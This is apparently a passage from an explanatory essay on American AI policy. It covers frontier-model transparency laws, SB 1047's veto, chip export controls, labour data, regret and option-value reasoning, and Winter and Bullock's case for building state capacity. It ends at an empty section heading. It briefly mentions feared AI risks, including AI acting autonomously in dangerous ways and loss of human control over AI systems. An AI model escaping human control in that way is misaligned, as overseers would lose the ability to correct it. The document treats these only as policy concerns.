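# AI policies that keep options open: transparency laws, chip export controls and labour data, and whether they are enough

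## Why AI policy began with measures that commit governments to little

American governments' first policies for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems were mostly modest. State laws require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Federal export controls restrict the supply of advanced chips to China. There are also efforts to collect data on how AI affects jobs. None of these measures limits what a developer may build. Supporters often say they preserve optionality, roughly meaning that they settle few questions now and leave governments with better choices later. The European Union instead wrote binding duties for developers of general-purpose models into its AI Act. The dispute over the American measures is about whether they are enough if AI improves faster than governments can legislate.

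### Frontier models and how lawmakers identify them

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes large amounts of data and computing power to build and that developers can use as the basis for many different products. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses these definitions, and its examples of frontier models in March 2025 came from eight companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Newer models are now more capable than those examples.

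Few firms can afford to keep building leading AI models. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), published in the newsletter Second Thoughts, put the cost of a leading model in the billions of dollars and counted only five companies that had been able to spend that much, with OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead. According to *Leading AI companies*, by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

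A law that applies only to frontier models needs a way to identify them, and legislators have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, which would take about four months on 10,000 chips running continuously, each performing 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI considers training compute a useful proxy for capability, since models trained with more compute tend to do better on standard tests. Developers can also estimate it before anyone has tested the model.

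A compute threshold can cover too many models or too few. Bommasani and colleagues cite estimates that the compute behind leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a fixed threshold soon covers models that are far from the frontier. Developers are also learning to build capable models with less compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had needed fewer than 10^26 operations, as the Chinese news site ITHome reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Some of the most capable models in the world may therefore fall below a threshold that legislators meant to cover them.

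### Grave forecasts, thin evidence

Between 2023 and 2025, legislators had to weigh forecasts of very serious harm for which there was little direct evidence. In an international assessment that Bommasani and colleagues drew on, 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sorted AI's risks by how strong the evidence for them was. Harm from scams, fake intimate images, biased outputs and privacy violations was already documented. For AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks, large-scale disruption of the labour market and loss of human control over AI systems, the evidence was growing but unclear. Experts reading the same evidence disagreed about this second group. Some thought the dangers were decades away, while others thought harm to whole societies could come within months. They also disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and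 there was some evidence for each view.

Governments face what Bengio's panel called the evidence dilemma. If they act on weak evidence, they may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared when the harm arrives, or with no remedy left, particularly if capabilities jump suddenly.

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this predicament in general terms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still steer it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow", in the words that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Americans, for example, had put millions of cars on the road before the chemist Arie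 Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to their exhaust in the 1950s, and by then manufacturers and drivers had strong reasons to resist controls.

Parson, an environmental lawyer, recounts that history in *Social Control of Technological Risks* but doubts that the dilemma is as crippling as its starkest versions suggest. Regulation of exhaust did eventually catch up. Parson finds that regulators have done well where a new technology causes harm by a familiar route, as when a new engine emits old pollutants. They have also done well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where engineers and operators built precaution into equipment and routine without fully understanding every way the systems could fail. AI does not closely resemble these successes. Parson puts it among the weakly defined technologies, whose harms depend heavily on what people choose to do with them, and which are hard to foresee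 and regulate.

Collingridge also thought control was possible. One of his remedies was to keep options open, by which he mainly meant technical options. A society with several technologies for the same job does not depend on any one of them. In the AI debate, "keeping options open" usually refers to governments' options.

The pacing problem, a separate and simpler difficulty, is that law changes more slowly than technology. Better foresight would not solve it, because a legislature can know exactly what is wrong with a statute and still take decades to fix it. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the free-market technology blog Technology Liberation Front, blames part of the gap on governments that have become more dysfunctional and less able to adapt.

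American email law shows how long the delay can be. Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986 because the existing wiretap law covered the interception of sounds and left digital messages largely unregulated. *Stored Communications Act* (2015), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that investigators needed a warrant for an email that a provider had held in electronic storage for 180 days or less, but only a subpoena or a lesser court order for an older one. People later began leaving years of email on their providers' servers. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires the government to get a warrant before taking such email from a provider, but bills to abolish the 180-day rule were still pending in Congress in May 2015. In March 2026 the lawyer Aaron Cooper proposed more changes to mark the act's fortieth anniversary, in *Harmonizing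 ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*.

A legislature that acts early has to guess what the harm will be, but if it waits until the harm is visible, it may then need years to respond. This is mainly why measures that produce evidence are attractive even before anyone knows exactly how the evidence will be used.

### SB 1047 and the turn to disclosure

California tried something more ambitious first. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or national bill to deal specifically with extreme risks from frontier models. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to put in place safeguards against catastrophic harm and be able to shut down any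 model they controlled. They would also have faced new liability if a model caused or materially enabled "critical harms", such as major cyberattacks or the creation of weapons of mass destruction. Cloud-computing providers would have had to monitor what their customers were developing, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the system.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, backed the bill, as did the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Wiener argued that legislators should for once act before a technology does harm, instead of waiting for the harm "and then wringing our hands", as societies usually do (quoted by Engadget in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, 2024). OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). The shutdown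 requirement worried people who release open models, which anyone can download and run, and the duty to monitor cloud customers looked to critics like surveillance. Others objected that the compute threshold could not be updated, so the bill might end up covering routine models while missing small, efficient and dangerous ones.

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) took up the complaint about the threshold, writing that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a solution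 based on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. These demands are hard to meet together, since rules meant to prevent a first catastrophe have to come before the evidence that would fully justify them, and Newsom did not say how much evidence would be enough.

On the day he vetoed California's AI safety bill, Governor Newsom announced that the state had enlisted leading experts, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their work became the California report of June 2025, which Bommasani and colleagues wrote under three senior academics and policy researchers, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. The report endorsed no particular bill. To address the evidence dilemma, it proposed policies that generate evidence: public disclosure, access for outside testers,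 protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harms after release.

They also recorded how much had changed in the nine months since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in a test, and OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Much of this information came from safety documents that the companies had published voluntarily. No law required them to keep publishing these documents or to report their results consistently.

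SB 1047's supporters also moved toward transparency rules. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working on AI safety legislation. In July 2025 Wiener rewrote SB 53, a bill that later became law, to focus on transparency and whistleblower protection. By that month New York's legislature had passed its own frontier bill, the RAISE Act, and a Republican in Michigan had introduced a third. All three bills required large developers to publish their safety protocols and left out SB 1047's liability provisions, although the New York bill also barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute the common emphasis on transparency partly to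 the fight over SB 1047. It presumably also helped that the leading companies already published some of this material and so had less to object to. The states were still free to pass such laws because the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 against a federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

### Amodei's three measures

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that safety advocates, including his own company, had so far concentrated on policies that "preserve optionality", prepare for a fast reaction later or give the world a better view of what is coming. His examples were transparency legislation, export controls on chips and data collection on AI's labour effects. He did not say in that passage which measure served which aim, though the rest of the essay makes their purposes fairly clear. He wrote that these measures had felt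 like all that was possible, but argued that they were "not enough" and that the time for this approach had passed.

Transparency laws were meant to supply evidence for later laws. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, or might act autonomously in dangerous ways, but it did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei feared that a law written then would impose many pointless requirements and miss the worst dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety rules. He suggests that requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy far more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute. He therefore wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents first, so that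 legislators could use what they learned to write narrow rules for the most worrying risks.

He sees a similar role for labour data. Governments are unlikely to make good policy on job losses they cannot measure, and they hold kinds of data that AI companies do not. Anthropic publishes an index of how people use its Claude models, but the index can show only part of what happens to employment.

Chip controls are meant mainly to preserve democracies' chance to shape AI from a position of strength, rather than to provide information. Amodei credits them with a large part of the US lead over China in AI, and wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves while denying both to adversaries. He expects advanced AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power, so that a country three years behind could be hopelessly outmatched. Unlike disclosure rules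 and labour statistics, the controls also burden other countries from the first day.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the main reason he changed his mind about whether such policies were enough. He thought it showed that frontier models are a real danger to cybersecurity. He also thought the policies emerging at the time were at least a year behind the technology, and he now favours mandatory testing and giving the government power to block dangerous releases.

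Amodei has a large commercial stake in these policies. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, as Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*. In November it was still preparing to list while Amodei, its chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Disclosure laws require relatively little of a company that already publishes safety documents, and mandatory testing may be a heavier burden for a smaller firm that reaches the threshold. But the testing regime he proposes could also block Anthropic's own products. His stake is a reason to look for support outside the company, especially for his claims about what chip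 controls have achieved, though it does not settle whether he is right.

His remark about what had felt possible also needs some qualification, because stronger rules were within reach in at least one state in 2024. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which needed only the governor's signature to become law. Amodei wrote two public letters about the bill at the time and says he had mixed feelings about it, for the same reason that he preferred transparency. Governor Newsom, and to some extent Amodei, doubted that rules written so early would address the right problems.

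## What "no-regret" and "optionality-preserving" mean

The phrase Amodei used, "preserve optionality", comes from finance and economics. Other writers on AI policy call much the same measures "no-regret" or "low-regret", terms from climate policy and statistics. People often use all three loosely to praise anything that looks cheap and sensible, but their exact definitions differ, so a policy can meet one without meeting the others.

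### No-regret and low-regret policies

In climate policy, a no-regret measure is worth taking even if its climate benefits are ignored. Vanuatu's national advisory board on climate change (NAB) defines such measures as ways of cutting emissions whose other benefits, such as lower energy costs and less local pollution, at least equal their cost to society. Insulating a draughty building may qualify, because the owner saves on heating whatever happens to the climate.

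A no-regret policy turns out at least as well as doing nothing in every future under consideration. This test is demanding because almost every law costs something. If AI progress stalls and the feared dangers never appear, a safety measure passes only if it has some other benefit that covers its cost. Better labour statistics might pass, since governments could use them for ordinary economic policy. Such a benefit is harder to name for a law about catastrophic risks from frontier models.

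Usage of these terms varies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, recommends "low-regret" actions, but its *Summary for Policymakers* (2022) defines these as options that bring net benefits under the current climate and a range of future ones, which is close to the strict meaning of no-regret. In the AI debate, *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies "no regret" to policies that will help whatever AI turns out to be. Their examples include transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They reject export controls, which they think would be hard to enforce and would make societies less resilient. They mainly argue that the measures on their list would help in any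 future. They do not weigh each measure's benefits against its costs, so they have not shown that the measures are no-regret in the strict sense.

Low-regret policies only have to come close to the best choice. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed judging a decision by its regret, the gap between its result and the result of the best available choice in the same circumstances. If C(i, j) is the cost of policy i in future j, then

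regret(i, j) = C(i, j) − the lowest cost of any available policy in future j.

A policy's maximum regret is the largest of these gaps across all the futures. Savage's rule, minimax regret, is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A low-regret policy is one with a small maximum regret.

Suppose a government thinks AI progress will be slow with probability 0.7 and fast with probability 0.3. It can do nothing, impose strict rules now, or prepare by hiring experts and collecting information, then impose rules only if progress turns out to be fast. The figures below are invented, and combine the harm from AI with the burden of the policy.

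| Policy | Cost if slow | Cost if fast | Expected cost | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Strict rules now | 20 | 30 | 23 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Prepare, then act if needed | 2 | 32 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Preparing has an expected cost of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 32 = 11, the lowest of the three policies. It also has the lowest maximum regret, although it is not the cheapest in either future. It is low-regret but not strictly no-regret, because it costs 2 more than doing nothing if progress is slow.

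A no-regret policy can also be nearly useless, so showing that a policy is no-regret does not show that it is enough. For example, a measure that caused no loss if progress was slow and reduced the loss from 100 to 99 if progress was fast would never do worse than doing nothing. Its maximum regret would still be 69, because strict rules would have limited the loss to 30 if progress was fast.

The probabilities in the table are open to challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting numbers on AI risk, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. In this example, the exact probability matters little. If p is the probability of fast progress, the expected costs are 100p for doing nothing, 20 + 10p for strict rules and 2 + 30p for preparing. Preparing has the lowest expected cost whenever p is between about 3%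 and 90%, so people who disagree widely about AI could still agree to prepare. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities. But both methods need the costs, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size.

A policy's regret also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Suppose the government could also subsidise rapid deployment of AI, gaining 60 if progress is slow and losing 200 if it is fast. The maximum regret of strict rules then rises to 80, because they lose 20 if progress is slow, whereas the subsidy would gain 60. Doing nothing stays at 70 and now ranks ahead of strict rules, although neither policy's outcomes have changed. Preparing still has the smallest maximum regret, but it is now 62, which is not low. Anyone who calls a policy low-regret should therefore say which alternatives they compared it with.

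### Option value and the value of information

Preparing does well in the table because the government can learn which future it is in before deciding on strict rules. Economists worked out the value of learning before deciding in the 1970s, while studying the destruction of natural land. The main papers were Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and one by Claude Henry the same year.

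The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government can keep the forest now and clear it later, but it cannot undo the clearing. In the example, keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if its plants turn out to contain very valuable genetic information, and 60 if they do not. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. The government should keep the forest for good in the first case and clear it later in the second, but it can only make that choice if the forest is still standing when it finds out.

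Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let B₀ be the later benefit of leaving the land alone and B₁ the later benefit of developing it, and let E stand for the average over possible futures, weighted by probability. Then

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]).

The left-hand term is the average result for someone who learns the facts before choosing, and the right-hand term is the result for someone who has to choose on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because a person who has seen the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them. Economists often call the difference quasi-option value, because it does not depend on any dislike of risk, unlike an older concept that does depend on attitudes to risk.

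The same calculation works for the AI example, with costs in place of benefits. If the government must commit now, its better choice is strict rules, at an expected cost of 23. If it knew which future was coming, it would do nothing in the slow one and impose strict rules in the fast one, at an average cost of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 30 = 9. The difference of 14 is the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning a fact before choosing. Preparing costs 2 in either future, so the net gain is 12.

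Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. A firm that can postpone building a factory may be able to see whether the price of its product rises or falls before spending money it cannot recover. Fisher showed that Dixit and Pindyck's option value has the same mathematical form as the environmental one. But Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two. The environmental measure is how much learning is worth to someone who has kept the choice open, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of keeping it open. In the AI example, the environmental measure is 14 and Dixit and Pindyck's is 12.

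Fisher also points out that postponing a decision is worth something only if the decision maker learns in the meantime and can still act on the information. Among the measures Amodei listed, transparency laws and labour statistics can give a government information, but they do not give it the power or the staff to respond. A government with emergency powers would still need information to know when to use them.

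Under the formula, option value is never negative, but it may be small. The OECD found few attempts to measure it, and their results differ. In a study of Costa Rican forests, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about improving the water quality of a lake in Iowa. The answers implied that people would want compensation for giving up the chance to wait a year and learn more, and that this compensation would be over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Because option value varies so much, supporters of an AI policy need to do more than say that the policy has it.

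### Planning without agreed probabilities

Climate planners have made decisions of this kind for decades. They use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that AI regulators face deep uncertainty too. It therefore recommends giving policymakers the capacity to act early and scale up their response, with rules that can change as conditions do.

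Methods for such problems favour robust policies, which do reasonably well across many futures, over the policy that is best for a single forecast. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) describes how governments have applied these methods to flooding in New Zealand and the Netherlands and to water shortages in the Colorado River basin. RAND, an American research organisation, developed one of these methods, robust decision making. Analysts start with a proposed plan, test it in a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plan and test it again.

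*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in southern California used it. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency had drawn up a 25-year plan that relied on much more groundwater and recycled water but ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, and it failed in about 120 of them. The agency defined failure as costs, including those of shortages, at least 20% above its best estimate. Costs were high when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least a tenth, less rain soaked into the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

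RAND then kept the plan's early steps but added a check every five years. If the gap between projected supply and demand had grown past a set limit, the agency would take corrective action. This reduced the number of failures to about 30. The agency chose a version of this adaptive plan that recycled more water and stored more from wet years, and that version failed in 25 cases. A fixed plan with every proposed improvement would have removed almost all the weakness RAND had found, but it would have been harder to carry out. Choosing between the adaptive and fixed plans is roughly the choice between preparing and strict rules in the table. The five-yearly check was useful because the agency also had corrective measures ready.

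RAND's analysis of terrorism insurance shows how much can depend on assumptions about what governments will do. In 2007 Congress was considering renewing a federal guarantee for insurers against very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND tried every level of compensation from zero to full and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money across a wide range of assumptions. The AI table similarly depends on the assumption that a future government will act in time if progress is fast.

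These methods are harder to apply to AI. The water agency's analysts had a working model of the region's water supply, but there is no comparably reliable model of how AI capabilities, harms and regulations affect one another. For now, robust decision making is more useful to AI policy for finding a plan's weak assumptions than for producing numbers.

### The four parts of a policy option

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price before a certain date. Dixit and Pindyck compared a firm's chance to invest with such an option, and the comparison also works for policy. To judge whether a measure preserves an option, one needs to know what must be given up to keep it and to use it, who can use it, and when it expires.

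The holding price, 2 in the table, is what people pay before anyone knows whether they will need the option. For a reporting law, it includes the cost of the developers' paperwork and the salaries of the officials who read it. When a government restricts chip sales, chipmakers and their foreign customers pay much of the price.

It also matters which body can exercise the option, because the parts of a government rarely act as one. California's legislature passed SB 1047, for example, but the governor vetoed it. An agency with the authority to issue rules can usually act faster than a legislature, but creating one is itself a commitment. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, notes that removing an agency's powers may take a political battle. He suggests creating institutes with money and qualified staff but limited powers, which legislators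 could strengthen or weaken later. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Exercising the option still leaves losses of 30 in the example, including the burden of the new rules and any harm they fail to prevent. These losses may grow as businesses come to depend on a technology, which was Collingridge's worry. A legislature may keep the legal right to restrict an AI system long after doing so would cause more damage than it can accept.

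Unlike share options, which have a stated expiry date, policy options usually lapse without any announcement. For example, a government can no longer keep a dangerous model private once its developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because others will have copied them. An option can also lapse before the harm occurs. If a new rule takes 18 months to write and enforce, it will come too late to prevent serious harm expected in 12 months. The IPCC similarly tells planners to allow for the time that adaptation takes.

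Dixit and Pindyck argued that a firm making an irreversible investment gives up its chance to wait, and should count that loss as part of the cost. The same applies to strict AI rules if they are hard to repeal, but legislators lose much less by acting early if they can easily amend the rules.

### Waiting, precaution and permissionless innovation

Preserving options differs from wait-and-see, in which a government takes no special measures until it knows more. In the forest example, waiting preserves the choice at no extra cost because the trees stay where they are. With AI, developers, customers and rival governments keep acting while a government waits. By the time it learns that it needs a rule, it may lack the staff to write one or the means to enforce it. This is why doing nothing costs 100 in the fast future, while preparing costs 32.

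The precautionary principle comes in weaker and stronger versions. The 1992 UN climate convention contains a fairly weak one. As the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises it, governments should not postpone precautions against serious or irreversible damage because full scientific certainty is lacking. Preparing is compatible with this version. Under the strongest version, nobody may undertake a risky activity until they have shown that it is safe, which for frontier models would mean strict rules now.

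A government that cared only about the worst possible cost would also choose strict rules, because they cost at most 30, while preparing could cost 32. Compared with preparing, strict rules would cost 2 less if progress was fast and 18 more if it was slow, which looks like a poor bargain. But someone who thinks preparation could fail, and that failure could be catastrophic and permanent, has a good reason to reject these numbers.

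*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes permissionless innovation, an approach associated with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, as one in which government mostly enforces existing law and encourages voluntary standards. In the example, a supporter of this approach could consistently oppose preparation if they put the chance of fast progress below about 3%. They could also doubt that the cost of preparation would stay at 2, because officials who begin by collecting reports may later ask for the power to license models. The second objection seems stronger because it doesn't require much confidence about the future of AI.

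If-then commitments are duties that begin only when a stated trigger is met. Several AI companies have adopted them voluntarily. Karnofsky cites Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, under which the company tests its models for listed capabilities and may need stronger protections if it finds them. One such capability is carrying out certain cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations without human help. A legislature could write similar triggers into law.

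Such a commitment gives up some freedom in exchange for speed. With an ordinary policy option, somebody still has to decide to act when the evidence arrives, and opponents can dispute the evidence or delay. An if-then rule sets the response in advance, much as the water agency's preset limit did. The trigger is hard to choose. If it is too low, it burdens developers for no benefit, and if it measures the wrong thing, a dangerous model may never set it off. Either mistake would be hard to correct once it was in a statute.

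### Hard cases

A reporting duty doesn't help if the office that receives developers' test results has no one who can interpret them. This is a realistic worry for American states, which Winter and Bullock think generally lack the capacity to use detailed reports. If the government in the example spends 2 on such a duty and then never responds to the reports, its total cost is 2 if progress is slow and 102 if it is fast. The expected cost is 32 and the maximum regret is 72, both slightly higher than if it did nothing.

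An unread report may still be useful, since an investigator might need it later. If there is more than about a 10% chance that someone will read the reports and get the government to act in time, the reporting duty has a lower expected cost than doing nothing. Publishing the reports should improve the odds, because researchers and journalists can read them too. Still, if legislators require reports without funding anyone to use them, they leave it to chance whether anyone can exercise the option the reports create.

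Retaliation can also make a control costly. Suppose a government restricts chip exports to preserve its lead. Its costs are initially the same as those of preparing in the table, but then the other country cuts off minerals that the first one needs. If this adds 10 to the cost in both futures, the expected cost is 21, still lower than for strict rules or doing nothing. If it adds 20, the expected cost is 31, the highest of the three. The control might still preserve the lead, so it could be optionality-preserving without being low-regret.

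Retaliation can also make the option expire sooner, for example if the target country builds its own chip industry. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the related objection that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Whether these objections defeat the case for actual chip controls depends on how the countries involved have responded.

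Delay can close off choices. The OECD discusses the argument that governments should postpone action on global warming until the science improves. Waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Early action can also cause lasting problems. The IPCC gives the example of seawalls, which protect people at first but can commit a community to staying in a risky place unless they are part of a longer plan. In such cases, neither acting nor waiting keeps every option open, so a government has to compare what it would permanently lose under each.

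Chip sales are a case of this kind. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that American policymakers may come to regret selling advanced chips to China if computing power is still scarce when the US military and intelligence services depend on AI. A government can later lift a ban on sales, though it may not be able to undo the other country's response, but it cannot get back chips that companies have already shipped.

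## The argument for building capacity before regulating

The fullest case for preparing first and regulating later comes from Winter and Bullock, whose essay *Radical Optionality* appeared in April 2026. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, a research and consulting group, and Charlie Bullock is a research fellow there who advises state and federal policymakers. They want governments to hold back from detailed rules on advanced AI while they build up the staff, information and legal authority that good rules would need. Their argument has four premises:

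1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology that powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
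4. Institutions capable of that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

### Testing the premises

Winter and Bullock leave the first premise for others to defend. It is a modest claim, and Bullock (2026) made it more modest when he restated the argument in July, assuming only some chance of transformative AI within "15 years or so". The Institute for Progress, a science and technology policy think tank, reviewed some of the relevant evidence in August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has found that the length of the software tasks these models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every seven months. A simple METR forecast has AI doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities overall, and progress in fields where answers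 are easy to check, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work. These are reasons to doubt that transformative AI is close, but they are not strong enough to reject the premise, which would require ruling out transformative AI for a decade.

Winter and Bullock support the second premise with the poor record of rules written in advance. In 1992 Congress regulated home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act, and personal computers soon made most of the act obsolete. SB 1047 might have become obsolete too. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes a broader problem. When better models came from ever larger training runs, governments could easily see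 who was building them and regulate a few big companies. Governments may lose that advantage if the gains come from elsewhere.

Uncertainty alone doesn't favour holding back from regulation, however. An engineer who can't tell whether a bridge is sound may reasonably close it. Winter and Bullock reach the opposite conclusion about AI by adding a rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They admit that this is almost as rough as the precautionary assumption that a change is harmful until proven otherwise. Some supporters of precaution argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that authoritarian states would continue the research if democracies restricted it, and that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Both are possible, but Winter and Bullock don't estimate how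 likely either is. The second premise is therefore a stronger argument for preparing than for delaying rules.

The third premise is hard to dispute if AI becomes transformative. Winter and Bullock point out that even committed libertarians would not let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. But "some oversight" could mean very little, and they consider the objection that private bodies could provide most of it. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that competing private organisations would handle the shortage of experts better than a single government regulator. He also argues that governing AI will require heavy use of AI, which governments are slow to adopt. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, also think traditional government tools are poorly suited to the problem. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which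 such a system would regulate.

Winter and Bullock agree that private bodies would be more flexible, but argue that both proposals still need a capable government office to license the private regulators and remove bad ones. A group of companies also has no legal power over a member that ignores its standards, and companies answer to their shareholders rather than to the public. This is a good reply to the claim that private governance makes state capacity unnecessary, but it doesn't show how much capacity the state needs, since an office that supervises inspectors can be much smaller than one that does all the inspecting.

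The fourth premise is plausible, at least for the United States. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Private companies can pay AI specialists many times a government salary, and federal hiring is slow. But the fourth premise is hard to reconcile with the first. If institutions take five years to build and transformative AI arrives in two, they will not be ready. If it is 15 years away, a government could wait before starting. The argument is strongest if the technology arrives soon after the institutions could be ready. Winter and Bullock accept part of this point, writing that preparation might no longer be enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were already appearing.

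### What governments would build

The essay proposes seven kinds of measure, mostly for the US federal government:

- Reporting and transparency requirements. Companies would give sensitive information, such as internal test results, to a federal office and publish what they safely can. Independent audits would come later.
- Whistleblower protection for employees who tell the government about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law.
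- Information sharing between agencies, allied governments and companies, with a guarantee that companies exchanging safety information will not be breaking antitrust law.
- Legal definitions that an agency can update, so that the meaning of "frontier model" does not depend on a number fixed in a statute.
- Testing. Congress would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced models, on a permanent legal footing and give it more money. Governments would also subsidise independent testers.
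- Security standards to stop foreign governments and criminals from stealing model weights. These would be voluntary, but a company might have to meet them to win federal grants and contracts.
- Hiring. Agencies would pay more and recruit faster, and a reserve of private experts could help in an emergency.

The whistleblower proposal would protect employees who report dangers that break no law, whereas many existing protections cover only reports of offences. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a similar model to the public without warning and broken no law, so an employee who raised the alarm might not have been protected.

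### What preparation costs

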